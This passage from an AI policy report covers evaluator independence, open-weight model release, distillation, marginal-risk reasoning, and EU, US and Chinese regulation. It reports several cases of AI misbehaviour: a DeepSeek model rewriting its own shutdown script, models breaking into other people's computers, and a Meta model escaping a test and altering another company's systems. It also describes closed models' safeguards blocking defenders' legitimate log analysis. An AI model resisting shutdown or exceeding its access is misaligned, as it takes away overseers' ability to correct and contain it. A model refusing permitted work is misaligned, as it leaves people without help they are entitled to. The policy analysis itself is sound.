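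Commercial secrecy is harder to assess. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it protects Anthropic's lead, and also protects the public if faster progress is dangerous. Someone who sees only the redacted version cannot tell which purpose a given redaction served, and Anthropic may not always be sure either.

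Neither reason justifies withholding the basic facts about an accident. A hacker or competitor would gain little from knowing when it happened, which model was involved, how many test runs were affected and when the company's staff found out. They would also gain little from knowing that an internal model exists and how long employees have been using it. Anthropic has published facts of this kind several times, so it is unlikely to be too dangerous for other developers to do the same.

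Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, says companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outsiders need the evidence to form a view. Publication would also expose evaluators who were too friendly or not very good, and let competitors copy good safety practices, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Cotra accepts that publication will never be complete. For example, METR's report on the OpenAI incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

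A developer loses little by showing its training records to a government inspector in confidence, because the inspector is not a competitor. The inspector can read the passages that METR could not discuss in public, and can compare the records of several companies that would never show them to each other. Government computers can be hacked too, and officials may later take jobs in the industry, so the most dangerous details should probably stay on the developer's premises, where inspectors can read them.

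Officials can also have a legal right to stay inside a company they supervise. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which might require an accountant to decline an audit, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

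Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. The criteria don't address friendships or the company's power to end the arrangement. The White House accord also commits its signatories to outside auditors, but if companies choose their own auditors, they would have much the same power over them.

A right of access is only useful to a government with enough staff to use it. The EU's small AI Office would struggle to match METR, which has six people studying Anthropic alone. Regulators can also keep their findings secret, as CAISI did when it stopped publishing its assessments in June. An official evaluator could at least follow METR's practice of stating what it examined, what it had to leave out, and whether the missing evidence affected its conclusion.

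## Open-weight release and the loss of control after publication

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people within about a day because it had never let anyone download the weights. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but once it does, it permanently loses the power to withdraw the model.

### Degrees of openness

Besides a model's weights, a developer can publish the training code, the training data and documentation of how it built and tested the model, under a licence that allows free use or sets conditions. Many developers release some of these and withhold others. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models and the code for running them, but withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The BigScience research project released the weights,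 data and code of its language model BLOOM, but under a licence that forbids some uses. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers have withheld the training code and data.

Developers of closed models also differ in how much access they allow. Some offer only an app or a chat window. Others let customers connect their own software to the model, or even fine-tune it through the developer's service.

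The weights matter most for controlling a model, since anyone who has them can adapt it to a new purpose. Other parts, such as the training data, matter more for understanding it. A regulator with only the weights can test what the model does but cannot see whose books the developer trained it on.

Licences give regulators only limited help in controlling how open-weight models are used. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They found that 85 per cent had an explicit licence, but only 21 per cent had an acceptable-use policy. About 61 per cent had a permissive licence of the kind programmers use for ordinary software, which leaves little legal room to forbid particular uses. Alibaba releases its Qwen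 models under such licences and has announced a usage policy, but the models' pages don't mention it. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a user never had to accept.

Even a clear prohibition may have little effect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade military use.

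### From upload to private use

To release a model, the developer uploads its weights to a site such as Hugging Face, usually with a "model card" that describes the model. A regulator then knows who the developer is and which model it has released, and can download and test the model without asking permission. But after the upload, the developer can no longer hold anything back. A regulator that wants to intervene in time has to act before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

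Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people copy them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The paper contrasts it with GPT-4o, a closed model. After an update in April 2025, outsiders found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. If gpt-oss had a similar problem, OpenAI could only publish a corrected model and hope that people switched. Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but determined users can still find copies elsewhere. Each copy makes it harder to intervene, because an order to withdraw the model no longer reaches everyone who has it.

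Some of these people fine-tune the model, mostly for harmless reasons. Fine-tuning can also remove its safeguards, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the cost of doing so at a few hundred dollars. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they train the model on ordinary data. The developer's safety test results then no longer apply to the modified model, and nobody has to test it again before it is used. This makes it harder to decide what a rule covers. The EU uses a compute threshold to decide when someone who modifies a model counts as a new provider, and most such changes would fall below it.

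People also upload their altered models, and others alter those in turn, merge several into one, or compress them to run on cheaper machines. Finding the developer becomes harder, because a model several steps down the line may have many makers in different countries. It can also be unclear which conditions still apply. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied this with a snapshot of more than 2.1 million model pages on Hugging Face. They took 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on their use, followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps, and checked whether each descendant's page still showed such restrictions. The share that did fell by half every 1.31 steps, or roughly

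R(h) ≈ 2^(−h/1.31)

where h is the number of steps from the original. After three steps, only about a fifth of the descendants would still show a restriction.

Xu and colleagues also found that the public record was clear enough to determine the restrictions on 38 per cent of models after one step and 9 per cent after seven. A missing notice doesn't make a model dangerous, but it leaves an investigator with little information. Python software packages, which declare their components in machine-readable form, showed no comparable loss, so openness alone does not explain it. In simulations, requiring every uploader to declare a model's terms helped even with moderate enforcement. A rule that descendants inherit their parents' terms needed almost complete enforcement, since some parents have no terms to pass on.

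When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer cannot see what they ask or what the model does. Regulators also have a much harder time learning what is happening, because no company has a record of everyone's use. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and the models' original developers cannot ban the people responsible.

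The largest models are difficult to run privately. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. Most people would have to rent the hardware, and a cloud company might notice them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk of misuse at the frontier. But they add that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for others to use.

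Tse and his colleagues work at Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, and at Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. Their framework leaves out the risk of losing control of a model because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. But such evidence would be hard to collect. Anthropic searched its own transcripts and discovered that its models had broken into other people's computers, whereas nobody can search the transcripts of open-weight models running on thousands of private machines.

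### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Closed models remain ahead of open-weight ones, which gives governments some time before anyone can download a comparable model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in web applications, with five attempts at each. A technical person with little security experience could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest needed an expert. The institute then looked for closed models with similar success rates and compared release dates. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5,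 which was five months older.

The upper figure of seven months comes from longer tests in simulated computer networks. In one, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack defenders who fight back, so success in them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. But the testers probably underestimated the open models slightly, because they did not try to find the best set-up for them.

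Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general ability vary more. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 benchmarks. Using the same index, Epoch AI later found an average lag of only four months since January 2026. That was slightly more than in October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the general gap had widened a little while the gap in hacking skills was shrinking.

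Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. One likely reason is that developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions that anyone can read. The British institute's direct tests are a better guide to the lag in hacking than a general index. Neither kind of estimate is much use for judging the lag in other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

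### How distillation shortens the lag

By training its model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation, a developer gains some of what the closed model's developer learned through expensive experiments and can skip part of that work. But the developer has to wait until it can use the stronger model, so distillation helps it narrow the gap but not get ahead.

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had used a platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and called distillation widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce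 Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

The timing may have limited how much Fable could contribute to K3. When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about three weeks in total because of the June withdrawal. If Moonshot did distil Fable, it probably did so late in K3's development.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). They can look for suspicious accounts and close them, but stopping distillation altogether would be difficult. Distillation also has legitimate uses. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, NVIDIA describes it as an ordinary way to improve and evaluate models, and wants legal action only against unlawful copying. NVIDIA has an interest here because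 it sells chips to companies that train and run open models.

Once an open model has acquired an ability through distillation, other developers can distil that model on their own machines, where no provider can stop them by closing their accounts. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models shaped theirs. A regulator who finds a dangerous ability in an open model may therefore be unable to trace where the ability came from.

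### What a rule on closed models can achieve

If a government requires the developers of closed models to check the identity of anyone who wants to use advanced hacking abilities, a criminal who fails the check has to wait until an open model has similar abilities. The wait is four to seven months if the British estimate holds. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a comparable open model would have been expected between August and November.

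The wait could be longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview. In the British and American institutes' joint test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but remained well behind the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital. Even so, a rule that applies only to closed models delays the spread of an ability but does not prevent it. If the rule also postpones a closed model's release, it postpones distillation from that model, so part of the delay carries over to open models.

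A few months can be valuable if defenders use them. A software company with early access to the best closed model can find and fix flaws in its products before criminals have a similar tool. It also has to deliver the fixes quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 per release. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

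### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, objected to judging an open model by all the harm someone could do with it. They proposed looking at its marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Publishing a model that explains how to write a scam email adds very little risk if a search engine and a dozen older models already explain it. Publication can even reduce risk if the model helps defenders more than attackers. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that governments should evaluate openness by how much it changes existing risk.

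The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on which existing tools are used for comparison. GLM-5.2 did no better on the British institute's short tasks than closed models from four months earlier, so in capability alone its release arguably added almost nothing. But the developers of those closed models can monitor their customers and ban them, whereas the safeguards on the open models barely hindered the institute's tests. A long attack in a simulated network also cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the equivalent Claude models.

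Without GLM-5.2, a criminal who expects to be banned from Claude would use the best earlier open model, so the right comparison for him is between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse in the simulated company network. Releasing GLM-5.2 can therefore add a good deal for him even if it adds little for a law-abiding Anthropic customer. The marginal-risk method can account for this difference, but only if the evaluator asks who is likely to misuse the model and what they could use instead.

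Each release also becomes one of the "existing tools" with which the next is compared. If eight releases in a row each raise the risk of a serious attack by 10 per cent over the previous level, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.1 (1.1^8). Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. A regulator could address it by also comparing each new model with the tools that existed at a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

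Few developers collect the evidence the method requires. OpenAI did so before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the model for misuse and reported that even these versions stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, but did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

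The argument is strongest for models far behind the frontier, where better tools are already easy to get. It is much weaker for a model that would be the most capable one available for unsupervised use, as GLM-5.2 was for hacking in June 2026.

### Benefits of publishing the weights

Open models can help people defend computer systems when the safeguards on closed models get in the way. After intruders broke into Hugging Face in 2026, its security team tried to analyse the logs with commercial closed models. The logs contained malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked the request because they could not distinguish the victim of an attack from an attacker. The team used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, as OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* recounts.

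Outside researchers also need weights for some of their work. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* finds that fine-tuning a model for a special purpose and examining its internals to learn how it works usually require them. Developers of closed models offer only very limited access for either. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some of that research may make closed models safer too.

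A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to another company or worry that the developer will change or retire the model. The American government's June order cut off Claude Fable 5's customers abroad, but no government could have cut off people who had already downloaded GLM-5.2. For countries without a frontier developer, this independence may be the strongest reason to want open models.

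Open models also put pressure on prices. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time. Companies can also adapt open models to languages and professions that large developers neglect. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic benefits of advanced open-weight models, so they inferred them from research on open-source software, which suggests that the benefits are large.

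A developer can preserve some of these benefits without full publication. For example, it can let selected researchers study the weights in a controlled setting or give security teams a version with fewer restrictions. But privacy and independence depend on users having their own copies. A government that restricts publication therefore reduces both, at least for the newest models.

### Safety work before release

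Developers of open models have to do most of their safety work before they publish. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas of this work: choosing the training data, training models to resist tampering, testing what they can do after tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them afterwards.

Filtering the training data looks like the most promising defence. If a model never learns how to make a dangerous virus, nobody can restore that knowledge by removing a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering out harmful material protected a model ten times more effectively than defences added later. In one case the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, and a different filter did not work when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss. Users can also give a model the missing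 information, for instance by connecting it to a search tool. It is also unclear how a developer could remove the knowledge needed to attack computers without removing what defenders need.

Training a finished model to resist tampering has been less successful. Some models withstand thousands of rounds of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to run that many in minutes for tens of dollars. With enough data and effort, an attacker can undo any open model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make this hard enough that fewer people succeed.

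Developers therefore need to test what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing the effects of hostile fine-tuning before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation standards for the particular risks of open weights and checks 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. Some developers may have done tests that they did not publish, but a regulator cannot rely on those.

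Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models test for the worst that a skilled user could get from the weights, and set stricter limits than they would for a closed model with the same abilities. They also recommend releasing risky models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let selected security companies examine the model in controlled settings, then opened its online service to more users, and planned to publish the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until that last step, Z.AI could still have changed the model or cancelled the release.

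## How governments treat open-weight models

By 22 October 2026, Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The EU excuses developers who publish weights from some duties unless their models are very powerful. The United States reportedly leaves these developers out of its pre-release review. China encourages them but has begun to make some of them register before publishing.

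### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties: to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

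This division makes sense. A company that wants to build on an open model can download and examine it, so it depends less on the developer's paperwork. But an author can't tell from the published weights whether the developer used their books.

The exemption for open models ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk. People who download the model can't do this on the developer's behalf, and the developer's only good opportunity to do it is before publication. Exempting the most powerful open models would remove this duty where mistakes are hardest to correct.

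The exemption therefore mostly helps the developers of smaller models. Some open-weight models may also fail the licence condition. Moonshot requires high-revenue companies that resell Kimi K3 as a service to sign a separate agreement, so K3 probably does not count as open-source.

### The American exemption

In the United States, developers of closed frontier models can submit them to a voluntary government review before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported on 5 August that the review framework exempts open models made by American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exemption covers Chinese models too. Outsiders can't confirm this while the framework is secret, and they have to guess at the administration's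 reasons for the exemption. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes it partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of startups.

The government can still test an open model after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But under the exemption, officials may not learn of a danger until other people have copies.

MacCarthy argues that any good reason for reviewing closed models also applies to open ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because a contractor had misconfigured the system, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, which could skip the review under the exemption just because Meta has decided to give up control of it.

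Critics often object that checking an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the instructions would have worked. He replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, because anyone who fine-tunes a closed model has to use the developer's service, and the developer can close the account. A better reply is that testers can learn what a criminal would get by examining a model with its safeguards already removed, as CAISI often does with closed models.

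### The July letter and the interests behind it

The exemption came shortly after a dispute over Chinese models. In July 2026 the administration was reportedly reviving a plan to ban these models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. On 22 July nearly 200 startups in the Little Tech Association asked President Trump not to ban them, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few large American suppliers.

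Two days later NVIDIA and 24 other companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also wanted more computing power for startups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of the weights after release, but argues that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'.

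Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first to sign. OpenAI and Google joined within about a day. Amazon was still missing on 28 July, but a later list published by Microsoft includes Amazon, though not Anthropic. That list had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

Other signatories besides Nvidia also stood to gain from open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that any company that sells AI hardware benefits when there are more models to run. Cloud companies can charge for hosting the models, and startups want a cheaper alternative to closed ones. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but Meta had opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers two weeks earlier. OpenAI and Google do sell closed frontier models.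 They could sign without giving up much, since the letter does not ask anyone to publish anything.

Anthropic has the opposite interest. It sells closed models, and the White House had just accused Moonshot of distilling one of them. Dario Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but the testing would apply to Anthropic itself.

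Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claim that broad access helps defenders. He expects attackers to have the advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

The letter's signatories also support rigorous evaluation. They differ from Amodei mainly about when a government should act, because they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and he wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for most products, which the maker can recall, but the case for testing first is stronger for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall published weights.

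### China's support for open release and its limits

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more power than any other government over which ones are released. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) is certain that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. So far it has mostly encouraged open-weight releases.

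*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why China supports open-weight models. China has far less computing power than the United States, but developers around the world help improve the models it publishes. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model. Banks, government offices and the military can run it offline on confidential data, without relying on a foreign supplier that could cut them off. Free models also win goodwill and influence abroad. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

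Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. A manager at Z.AI said the company has to publish them to enter the American market because people there "just don't accept your API", meaning access to a model on the company's own servers. Other companies prefer to sell a closed service. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen 3 Max.

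In a speech in July, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" but also for "security and controllability". Webster concludes that the government wanted both but had not decided how to balance them. Earlier that month, the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). In May, Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, had proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would file basic models with a regulator. Frontier models would undergo a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Developers would generally not publish models that bear on national security.

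The Chinese government has tightened its position since August. On 16 October it published a draft list of technologies whose export it would prohibit or restrict, with 23 additions related to AI. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. EconoTimes reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. It is unclear how these rules would apply to a general-purpose model that is good at both.

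Developers already have to register some exports, even though the list is still a draft. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, completed the registration for publishing their models and licensing them abroad. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some recent models and some it had not yet released, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The ministry can hardly have tested unfinished models, so the registration looks more like a record of who is publishing than a safety check. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that an account linked to state television said companies could carry on with their business "as usual". But a government that keeps such a register can later refuse registrations.

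According to the same state-linked account, the draft covers transferring a Chinese model itself or running it on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or the developer's servers. The US government did the reverse in June by restricting access to two hosted Anthropic models. China's approach fits the technical facts better, since a developer can withdraw a hosted service but not a model it has already transferred.

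DeepSeek now makes a similar distinction. Under a policy it published on 3 December, a model needs separate approvals for online use and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones, which is a form of the marginal-risk test. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12 per cent with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, so the higher figure is the relevant one when deciding whether to publish them.

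### Countries that rely on other countries' models

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS in October, treats the Chinese draft as a possible shift away from open release and considers what that shift would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. Many of these countries have built on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme and the city government of Rio de Janeiro, for example, both used Qwen for recent models.

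If China stopped publishing weights, these countries would keep the models they have but would not get better ones. A hospital could keep using an old model for years, but a security agency would have a more urgent problem because attackers might be using newer models.

Europe is in a similar position. The think tank CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that Europe would replace one dependence with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. The paper estimates that models from Mistral, the leading European developer, are 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones. CFG recommends using public procurement, worth about €2 trillion a year, to support European developers of open models. European governments would then have more say over the publication of models, since they can regulate European companies more easily than Chinese ones.

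### Testing before release and restricted access

A government can require developers to test a model while they still control its weights, and forbid them to publish the weights if the model fails. This requirement works best on companies with staff and property in the country, such as Meta in the United States or Mistral in France. It has no effect on models that people have already copied.

It is also hard to apply to foreign developers. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the American market for every model, foreign or domestic. This would matter to Moonshot, which sells access to its models and wants licence fees from large resellers, but a developer that only uploads files has less to lose. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would have to agree to it. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China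 also has an interest in preventing them.

A regulator could allow access in stages rather than simply approve or prohibit a model. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release for open-weight models, and CFG wants developers to open a model further as they provide more evidence that it is safe. In CFG's scheme, only researchers with verified credentials could download some models, as they do with medical data from UK Biobank. Others could work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. This is safer, because one leaked download could make the model public for good. Staged access also gives testers time to find problems, but it can't prevent a foreign company from publishing a similar model in the meantime.

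### Whether model weights are speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a government order that blocks speech before it is published.

The best-known precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program and a paper about it, but the State Department refused him permission under its export rules. He sued, and a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. An article in the legal publication Lawfare discusses the case but argues against a right to distribute weights, partly because programmers can read source code, while nobody can read a model's billions of numbers in the same way. Another Lawfare article replies that a language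 model is a model of human expression and so has a claim to be "pure speech", though it concedes that this is contestable.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, but it still classifies a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open and recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system regardless. This is sensible advice for a legislature that doesn't want its law struck down. The legislature could, for example, limit licensing to models with specified dangerous abilities, give officials a short deadline for decisions, and let developers appeal to a court.

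### Export controls on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have covered model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted any model whose weights were already public. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the government's explanation that the benefits of publishing open models without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". No replacement rule has required a licence for weights.

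The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one. There is little point in guarding a weaker model when anyone can download a better one. But each new open release would have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered, and many of those releases now come from China.

The exemption for published weights could also have encouraged developers to publish. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered the weights of an advanced model trained on American-controlled hardware unless the developer made them public. A foreign company could therefore have avoided needing a licence by publishing its weights, which would have made them available to everyone, including the countries the rule was meant to exclude.

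A government could remove that exemption and treat publication as an export, as China's registration scheme appears to do. The United States could then stop Meta from uploading a dangerous model, if the courts allowed it, but it could not easily stop a Chinese company such as Moonshot. Nor could any government use an export rule to get back copies that people have already downloaded.

Controls on closed models can also send customers to open ones. According to an article in Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic and advertised it as a model customers could use regardless of borders.

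### Duties on hosting sites and cloud providers

Most people download models from sites such as Hugging Face and run the larger ones on rented machines. MacCarthy argues that an American ban could work because it could reach Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A duty on cloud companies could limit the use of copies that already exist, which the rules on developers cannot do. It would also be less open to a free-speech objection than a ban on publishing, because it would regulate the rental of computers.

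Small models are harder to control because someone can run one on a laptop, and CFG notes that copies spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks. A customer could also use a cloud company in another country. MacCarthy answers that governments ban child sexual abuse images even though they cannot remove every copy, and that a ban would at least keep dangerous models away from ordinary users. This argument is good when the harm grows with the number of offenders, but weaker for biological weapons, where a single determined user might be enough.

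Hosts would also have to recognise the banned model. They can identify an exact copy of a file automatically, but a fine-tuned version is a new file, and the public record often doesn't show which model it came from. A duty on hosts would therefore work better if uploaders also had to declare the original model.

US officials have threatened broader measures against Chinese companies they accuse of illegal distillation. ComplexDiscovery points out that the measures would have different effects. If the government put Moonshot on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, American companies could not supply it with controlled goods such as advanced chips, but Americans could still download its models. Sanctions could restrict Americans' dealings with the company, so they would matter more to businesses that pay Moonshot or have a contract with it.

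### Liability and safe harbours

A government can also let victims sue a developer that carelessly published a dangerous model. Courts would rule only after the harm had happened, so this would not be prior restraint. The threat of a lawsuit gives American and European companies an incentive to test their models, but it gives little incentive to a developer with no property in the victim's country. The victim would also have to show which model caused the harm and who had altered it, which is impossible for many models on Hugging Face.

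Governments can instead reward companies with a safe harbour, which protects them from a legal risk if they meet certain conditions. American AI companies are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving this protection to companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Because the scheme would be voluntary, it would raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban. It would also give users a tested alternative to Chinese models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) similarly argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority.

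The proposal's weakness is that its release schedule would put evaluators under pressure to approve each model, because customers would be waiting for the release and the company's legal protection might depend on it. More American open models would also not remove the untested ones. A simpler safe harbour could limit the liability of any developer whose model passes an independent test, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. This would reward testing without pushing developers to publish models they have doubts about.

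## The pace of development against the pace of rule-making

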